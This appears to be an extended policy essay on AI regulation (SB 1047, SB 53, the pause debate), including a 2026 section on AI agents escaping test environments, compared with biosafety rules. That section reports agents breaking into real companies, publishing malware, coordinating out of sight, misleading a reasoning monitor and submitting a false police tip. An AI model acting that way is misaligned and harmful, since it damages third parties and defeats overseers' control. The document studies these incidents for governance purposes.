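Developers probably also could not have used the time as the signatories hoped. The institute admitted that its wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Six months was enough to write a safety protocol, since Anthropic published one that September, but it did so without pausing. Proving a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt was much harder. Developers still could not do it in 2026, so a pause until they could would have lasted for years.

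### Two assessments of the biological model

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argued that the institute had copied one of the worst features of the 1975 conference by letting a closed group of experts decide what the public should worry about. The public could read the 2017 principles but had no say in the agenda of the invitation-only meeting that produced them. Several well-known critics of the industry, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, were missing from both the meeting and the list of signatories. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had denounced the pause letter as fear-mongering that exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for it.

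Blue and Hogan thought the AI version was worse than the original in some ways. Publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 conference and limited it to laboratory hazards they understood. Many of the people behind the 2017 principles had money at stake in AI, and they focused on speculative future dangers even though researchers had already documented present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Paul Berg himself had warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for scientists to agree with the public on how to regulate it.

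Blue and Hogan's criticism fits the 2017 principles better than it fits the pause letter. The letter's signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and asked for regulators with real authority. But the institute's process for producing the letter supports the criticism, because most signatories first saw the text when they were asked to sign it. Blue and Hogan's argument is also almost the opposite of the claim that rules are premature, because if AI is already hurting people, rules against those harms are late.

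Vermeer asked a different question, which was what AI would have to be like for the biological model to suit it. He compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and described three possible futures:

| If AI turns out to be | The closest model is | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology | Governments can control the equipment and share the benefits through an international body |
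| Of little danger | The internet | Private groups can agree on standards |
| Very dangerous but easy to build | Genetic engineering | Governments cannot control the equipment, so they have to rely on trusted bodies and shared norms |

Vermeer cited encryption as a warning. The U.S. government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption software, but determined users got it anyway, American companies lost business, and the weakened versions left security holes that lasted for decades. He concluded that governments should be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

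Like others, he thought the 1974 moratorium had succeeded partly because the field was small, but he also stressed that its members agreed on the risks. AI researchers did not agree on the risks of AI, and he thought a moratorium was unlikely to succeed unless they did. An incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might change this.

The problem with his third scenario is that if dangerous AI is easy to build, many people will build it, and shared norms may fail to stop one of them, as they failed to stop He Jiankui. Frontier models in 2024 were closer to his first scenario, since they were expensive and needed large numbers of specialised chips. By his reasoning, their developers needed something more like nuclear inspection than a new Asilomar conference.

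### What SB 1047 would have required

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the legislature had endorsed the 2017 Asilomar principles in 2018, and it quoted the pause letter at length. But the bill would not have paused AI development. It also had no equivalent of a biosafety committee, because developers would not have needed anyone's permission to train or release a model.

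*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the final text as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. The committee estimated that this was about ten times the computation used to train any model of the time. A company that adapted a covered model became responsible for the new version only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation figures but not the dollar amounts.

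The bill was about "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or comparable disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer would have had to:

- **before training:** protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with testing procedures
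- **before release:** assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards
- **afterwards:** hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

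Companies that rented out large clusters of computers would have had to check who their biggest customers were. Vermeer had noted that governments find it much easier to control physical equipment than software.

### Why opponents thought it was too early

Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared fears of AI turning evil with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, was still unconvinced. In Time he urged the governor not to let fear-mongering about "hypothetical harms" hold back a young technology. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress similarly complained that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" at the expense of demonstrable harms, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The objection was still that the danger was remote, though critics no longer needed to say it was centuries away. Wiener answered that the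 leading developers themselves acknowledged these risks.

Zoe Lofgren, who led the eight, put more weight on how little people knew. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on federal guidance nobody had written yet. She was right that standard tests did not exist. But the final bill only asked developers to consider such guidance, and let them choose their own tests. Such a rule takes less knowledge to write than a list of approved precautions. The drawback is that a developer may not learn whether its precautions amounted to "reasonable care" until it is in court.

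Lack of knowledge also caused two specific problems. An early version of the bill let developers escape most of the requirements if they certified, before training a model, that it would not have dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and the committee removed the provision. The second problem was that someone could make a safe model dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computation that would make them legally responsible for it. The committee cited figures suggesting that about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra training can start to change a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4 had reportedly learned from 13 trillion. In response, the committee let officials revise the computation threshold as they learned more.

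Other opponents worried mainly about the harm regulation could do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted less innovation and investment and a weaker American lead. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist who helped run Stanford's AI institute, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that developers would become defensive if they were liable for misuse they could not foresee. She also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ng added that safety researchers need open models to study.

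According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that he had amended the bill to meet such concerns. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so it did not cover a copy that a student had downloaded. Li conceded that academic models were below the $100 million threshold, though she hoped that public funding would one day lift them above it. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, took the opposite view on innovation, expecting the bill to encourage safety research.

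Ng also argued, separately from his concern about timing, that lawmakers should regulate the uses of a general-purpose technology rather than the technology itself, just as they regulate blenders rather than electric motors. The Stanford panel had said much the same in 2016. But if a model, unlike a motor, can give users instructions for building a bomb, the danger is present before anyone has chosen an application for a regulator to examine.

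Hardly anyone needed to argue that the time gained would be useless, because the bill did not delay anything.

### Governor Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous month.

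He objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the public might feel safer than it was. The bill would also hold a large model to strict standards even when someone used it for the most basic tasks. He wanted rules that took account of where people used AI and that rested on "empirical evidence and science".

The point about small models is a reason to cover more models, not to leave the large ones unregulated. The bill used size only to decide who had to run tests, and the tests would have measured the danger more directly. It would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, by requiring companies to record test results and report incidents. This is a mild form of Collingridge's dilemma, since Newsom wanted to learn more before regulating, but regulation was one way to learn. His case is stronger against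 the ban on releasing risky models, which depended on a judgement that nobody yet knew how to make reliably.

### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise him. They recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener wrote a narrower bill along these lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

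| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies whose yearly revenue is above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
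| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Newsom thus accepted the same computation threshold he had criticised a year earlier. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a crude threshold does little harm if a company that crosses it only has to publish documents and report accidents. The revenue test also spares universities and small companies most of the work.

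A draft of the bill from 2025 still required audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis that the delay would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The delay was a sensible answer to the complaint that a rule is premature, because companies and auditors would have known what to prepare for and by when. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

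SB 53 covers private companies regardless of who funds them, which American rules on gain-of-function research have never done. But it mostly requires each company to follow a plan it wrote itself. A company may change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its commitment to pause.

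### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the most developed case against early restrictions. They called AI "normal" because they thought it resembled electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them.

Their argument depends on the delay between inventing something and using it widely. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Such failures make hospitals careful. Narayanan and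 Kapoor expected people to see the harms as AI spread, so they expected *W*, the years of warning in the earlier example, to be long.

They contrasted two kinds of policy, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences. They thought it would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper, and that it would leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether its user is a marketer or a fraudster, so improving spam filters makes more sense than trying to build a model nobody can misuse.

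Narayanan and Kapoor combined three of the "too early" objections. They thought that extreme dangers were speculative, that nobody could put a meaningful probability on them, and that restrictions would make things worse. But they still wanted governments to act without waiting, by funding research on risks, requiring openness from developers, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. Much of this is in SB 53. Resilience also takes time to build, so that work has to start early.

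Its weakness is that people usually become resilient by recovering from failures. This works for fraud and software bugs, which happen constantly, but less well for an engineered pandemic, where the first failure might kill millions of people.

The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members expected AI to transform the world within years. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues pointed out that doctors and lawyers were already consulting chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. They also thought AI could speed up AI research. A company can use a new model in its laboratory the day training ends, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories would give the public no warning. This reply looked stronger by November 2026, when Anthropic declared it had met its own threshold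 for automated research.

In a follow-up in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stood by their view and explained that "normal" did not mean predictable. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built much stronger general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted that it would arrive soon, but they agreed that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

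## AI agents escape test environments, and what biosafety practice would have required, 2026

When Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047 in 2024, he called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical harms". Two years later, several AI developers disclosed that models undergoing hacking tests had broken into the computers of companies with no part in the tests. The damage they reported was far smaller than the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. But biologists have long dealt with accidents in which something dangerous escapes the place where it is being studied, so the incidents allow a fairly direct check of whether biosafety practice would have helped.

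### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to The Decoder, they broke in to steal the answers to the test. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* adds that they also reached an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

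OpenAI allowed METR (2026) to investigate the incident. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from another research group to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, where they concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. The incident was much larger than people had believed. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI could remove material from METR's report, but METR said it had noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

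There had been warnings. OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier episodes involving the software the agents later used to escape. In May, agents used it to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage.

### Anthropic's four cases

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. After reviewing 141,006 runs, it reported three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by one outside company, Irregular. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had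 left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
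| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public software library, from which 15 real systems installed it | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic at first mostly blamed the set-up, describing the incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends. Its own prompts had misinformed the models, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

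By 9 September Anthropic had admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. Its researchers had since restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thought the models were biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and reckless in pursuing a narrow task. Even the research model that stopped may have done so by luck, since it usually kept attacking when the researchers reran it.

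Anthropic investigated its own accident in a week, and its first conclusion was less embarrassing than the corrected one. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, but it was not obliged to do either.

### Other developers, and a false tip to the police

A similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had intentionally given the model internet access, as it routinely did in such tests, but has since stopped doing so.

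Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, later described milder cases. Among other things, Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had accessed data that was meant to require a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

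In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The website's records show the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

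### The Mythos 5 case under laboratory rules

The table applies a high-containment laboratory's procedures, step by step, to the test in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The last column is inference, since nobody has rerun the test under those procedures.

| Laboratory step | What happened in the test | Would the step have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist writes a risk assessment | Anthropic later conceded that it had to rethink the danger of tests whose targets are all fictional | Possibly, if someone had asked what the model would do with a connection |
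| A committee with outside members approves the work | No outside body had to approve it | Possibly, but the plans would have described a closed environment |
| Staff verify the containment before starting | Neither company checked every route to the internet | Probably |
| Trained people do the work | The model worked alone for at least ten hours | Possibly, since a person would probably have noticed that the software library was real |
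| Someone has the authority to stop | Nobody was watching closely enough to use it | Only with live monitoring |
| The laboratory reports accidents by a deadline | Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days after finding the cases | No, because the harm was already done |

The third step would most likely have exposed the failure. Under CDC's biosafety manual, level 3 laboratories are to verify their containment before they open and again every year. At level 4, staff inspect the essential systems each day before work begins. The equivalent here would have been an engineer trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic wrote that "careful validation of all internet access paths" beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

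A committee would have been less reliable. Its members review what applicants tell them, and both companies believed the connection was closed. The committee could most usefully have asked which company was responsible for checking.

Biosafety practice would also have required a second barrier. Under the 1976 NIH guidelines, a biologist who used a hardier strain needed stronger physical containment. Anthropic had similarly increased the risk by turning off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so that it could measure everything the model could do. This left the isolation of the test environment as almost the only protection. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" where it needed several.

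Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices, many of which a biosafety officer would recognise:

- Testers verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- They have the model try to escape under close human supervision, with no internet connection, before the real test.
- They confirm that the task can be solved, because a model whose target is unreachable tends to look for another one.
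- The prompt sets limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and does not merely describe the environment.
- A monitor watches each run, ends it if the model exceeds those limits, and alerts a person.

These rules are sensible, and Anthropic wrote them in about a month. This weakens the objection that people know too little about AI to write good rules, at least for containing tests. But Anthropic asked its partners to commit to the practices, and no inspector visits to check whether they comply.

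The same steps would have worked differently in the other incidents. OpenAI's environment was closed, so an ordinary check of the connection would have found nothing wrong. Stopping work after the episodes in May and early July to find out what the agents were doing would have been more likely to help. In the British test and the Philadelphia case, the developers wanted the model to be online, so only a risk assessment could have helped, if it had covered what would happen when the model found a form it should not submit.

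Earlier detection would have helped Anthropic too. The first of its four cases happened in January and the next in April or later, and both were in tests from the same partner. If Anthropic had found the January case at the time, it would probably have checked the partner's other tests before they did any harm.

### What American laboratories have to report

Biologists' deadlines for reporting accidents depend on the organism. Under the NIH guidelines, an institution generally has 30 days to report a significant accident with recombinant DNA, but must immediately report one that clearly exposes someone in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 or above. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that discovers the theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin must notify the government immediately and send a full report within seven days.

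These rules produce records of many accidents. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) counted 727 reports to CDC from 2004 to 2010 and 11 laboratory-acquired infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2024) found published accounts of 309 infected people and 16 escapes from laboratories. Both counts are probably too low, because the first relies on laboratories reporting themselves and the second includes only published cases.

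The figures show that accidents still happen under biosafety rules, but not how many the rules prevented. Precautions that block known routes of infection presumably prevented some. In *Catching bugs*, the think tank IAPS studied the Select Agent Program as a model for AI and judged that the program seems to have had a positive effect overall.

Anthropic's reporting in July compares fairly well with this. It identified the three cases on a Friday and began notifying the affected organisations on the Monday, well within 30 days, though not "immediately". The Philadelphia case looks worse, but a biosafety reporting deadline might not have helped, because such deadlines usually start when someone discovers the accident. A developer that searches its records slowly can therefore meet every deadline and still leave a victim uninformed for months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached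 by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves, so they depended on Anthropic's search to learn of them.

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but it defines them mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The false tip would probably not have qualified, and perhaps none of Anthropic's four break-ins would have either.

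### Where software differs from a germ

Software and viruses can both be copied, but the incidents did not involve the kind of copying that makes a virus so dangerous. In Anthropic's first three cases, no model copied itself out. The models sent commands to the outside world from computers that Anthropic or its partner controlled, so ending the run would have ended the attack. An escaped virus can't be stopped that way. The comparison with a virus would be much closer if a model's weights ever got out.

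Copying also created a problem of scale. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A laboratory that did an experiment a few dozen times would probably never see an accident that rare, but a developer that runs its tests many thousands of times should expect to see it. An AI company may therefore need stronger containment than a biologist would. Copies can also work together, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

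The more basic difference is that an AI agent can look for a way out, whereas tuberculosis bacteria only drift through a gap in a seal if there is one. Hacking tests reward a model for finding weaknesses, and Anthropic acknowledged that such tests create pressure towards persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. A laboratory tests its walls for leaks, but an AI developer has to test its containment against an agent that searches for weaknesses and may know of one that the developer does not.

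An agent can also mislead the system monitoring it. When Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, the type that reviews a model's written reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. A pressure gauge in a biosafety level 3 laboratory does not have this weakness. The new monitors that block actions while a model is working reliably caught the case.

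Developers can change the model itself, much as biologists can weaken an organism to help contain it. To see what bad training does, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that could be passed by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. In a simulated copy of a test that Mythos 5 had failed, it took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. This is an improvement, but still far from the standard that NIH set for weakened *E. coli* in 1976. The 30 percent figure is also uncertain, since a model may behave differently in a simulation.

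AI accidents are in one respect easier to investigate than biological ones. A laboratory often cannot reconstruct how a germ escaped, but Anthropic had a written record of every action in the runs it examined, and it could restart a run from the middle to see what would have changed the outcome. It eventually searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding another case as serious. Developers can therefore learn from AI accidents, but they had no duty to look at the evidence, which had been available to them from January onwards.

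The last difference is funding. Labs must follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of public funding, so a copy of those guidelines for AI would not have bound OpenAI or Anthropic, which are privately funded. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the United States still has no single biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program.

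That program is the better model for AI companies, because it also covers privately funded laboratories, which have to register and accept inspections. IAPS presents it as a precedent for licensing AI while it is still in development, which is when all these tests took place. But the program relies on a list of known dangers, such as anthrax. A list for AI would be harder to write, because a regulator would have to decide which models to cover before anyone had tested what they could do.

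### A virologist's complaint, and two proposals for keeping records

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks people would never forgive her own field for what AI companies did in 2026. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the incidents as a satire about virus leaks. "Lab 1" lets a new virus infect a competitor, "Lab 2" leaks some of its own viruses while boasting about how dangerous they are, and Labs 3 and 4 soon announce leaks too. After each episode, Rasmussen imagines an ordinary person's response, which starts as a call for an investigation and ends as the view that these people should not regulate themselves. She points out that real virologists are already subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

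Rasmussen is right that the two fields are treated differently. A laboratory that loses a listed pathogen has to tell the government, which can suspend its work. No American agency had comparable power to close an AI company's test environment. But she also writes that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", which overstates how strict the rules are. Federal rules did not stop the bird flu experiments of 2011, and later rules still mostly don't cover privately funded work.

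Some of the harsher judgement is also fair. A pandemic virus could kill millions of people, whereas the companies that Claude broke into could repair their systems. This defence of the AI companies weakens as models become more capable, and the companies can hardly rely on it while warning that their technology might be catastrophic. Many of their staff drew a similar conclusion that summer and asked for a slower pace.

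Better records would help settle how dangerous these accidents are. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses, built on existing systems such as the Select Agent Program's. The registry would cover incidents involving AI used in biology, such as an automated laboratory making the wrong organism, but not a model hacking a software company. GovAI also wants people to show that they meet biosafety standards before using AI models with high-risk biological abilities, which would extend such standards to some privately funded biologists.

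METR's proposal is closer to what happened in 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including why the agents acted as they did. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across all the major developers. Such a log would be most useful if it included near misses. OpenAI's agents were communicating in unexpected ways in May, about two months before they reached Hugging Face, and an outside reader of the log could have asked why.

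## AI leaders ask for a slower pace, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the U.S. government to help make a slowdown possible. By mid-September the heads of the largest companies wanted an actual slowdown, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. The U.S. government responded by asking the companies to police themselves, and they kept releasing more capable models.

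### What the July statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It said people might need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down. Its signatories therefore asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

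The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not list the tools needed to slow down, but one would have to be a way to check compliance, because a company cannot see from outside how fast a rival is training its next model.

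By the next day 1,224 people had signed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI had also helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

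The statement is more like the biologists' letter of 1974 than the pause letter of 2023, since many of its signatories would have to slow down themselves. But Paul Berg and his colleagues put off their own experiments at once, while the 2026 signatories gave up nothing by signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have noticed this difference. He signed because the statement would help people see that others also thought coordination might be necessary, but he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for it voluntarily, before the government got involved.

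### Why Amodei changed his mind

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed less than seven weeks earlier and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He was also alarmed by how OpenAI's agents had cooperated to attack Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

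Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could not make use of the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says this objection no longer applies because newer models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

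There is good evidence that researchers can now learn from the models they have. For example, within about six weeks of disclosing the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic had rerun it and learned something about why the model kept attacking. Anthropic could not have learned this from any model from 2023.

Amodei is less convincing about 2023, because he considers mainly one use of the time. The signatories of that year's letter also wanted developers to write safety protocols and governments to set up regulators, neither of which requires experiments on a deceptive model. An engineer could have worked out in 2023 how to check that a test computer is really offline. Amodei himself lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now. A pause in 2023 would still have been of some use, though probably less than one in 2026.

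It is harder to judge whether an extra year or two would be enough. If the models of 2023 were like bacteria, those of 2026 may turn out to be like mice, which are much more similar to people but still give misleading results about some things. If researchers learn more from more capable models, slowing down also delays the most useful findings. Amodei's plan partly avoids this problem because he wants to slow progress, not halt it, so researchers would keep getting better models to study.

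The slowdown would have to be large. Suppose a dangerous capability is *T* years away at full speed. If developers advance at a fraction *s* of that speed, it arrives after *T*/*s* years, so they gain *T*/*s* − *T* years.

| Time until the danger at full speed | Speed needed to gain one year | Speed needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One half | One third |
| 6 months | One third | One fifth |

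A slowdown might not feel drastic. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes progress at twice the normal rate, so halving the speed at that point would only return it to normal. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast."

Amodei had also made an objection that better models do not resolve. In an earlier essay, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped. This is an objection that the rules would do more harm than good. To overcome it, he needed a plan that included his competitors and eventually China.

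### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuous access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
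2. **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require other companies to take it. The other steps depend on it, because a limit on the pace of AI development is of little use if nobody can tell who is breaking it. The first step is also the one most like biosafety practice.

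| | Institutional biosafety committee | Embedded evaluators, as proposed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | At least five people, two of them from the surrounding community | Professional evaluators from outside the company |
| When they look | Mainly before an experiment starts | Continuously, including while a model is in training |
| What they can do | Refuse to approve riskier experiments | Verify, report and help to assess |
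| Why the institution accepts them | It wants to keep its NIH funding | Anthropic volunteered, and governments might compel the others |

The evaluators would know more than a committee does because they would have an employee's access. Someone with that access could have checked whether Anthropic's hacking tests were really offline. But a committee can refuse permission, while Amodei describes the evaluators' job as providing information.

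Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks put up with supervisors only because governments require them and can impose huge fines. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees to end up applying for the same kind of jobs. He thinks the arrangement is more like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to audit the energy company properly.

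Karpf is right that access without power is a weak check. However, biosafety committees have a similar conflict of interest, since most of their members may work for the institution they oversee. The system relies on NIH's power to cut off the institution's funding. A law requiring AI companies to admit evaluators would not fully meet Karpf's objection unless someone could also act on what the evaluators found.

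### Why companies that agree may still race

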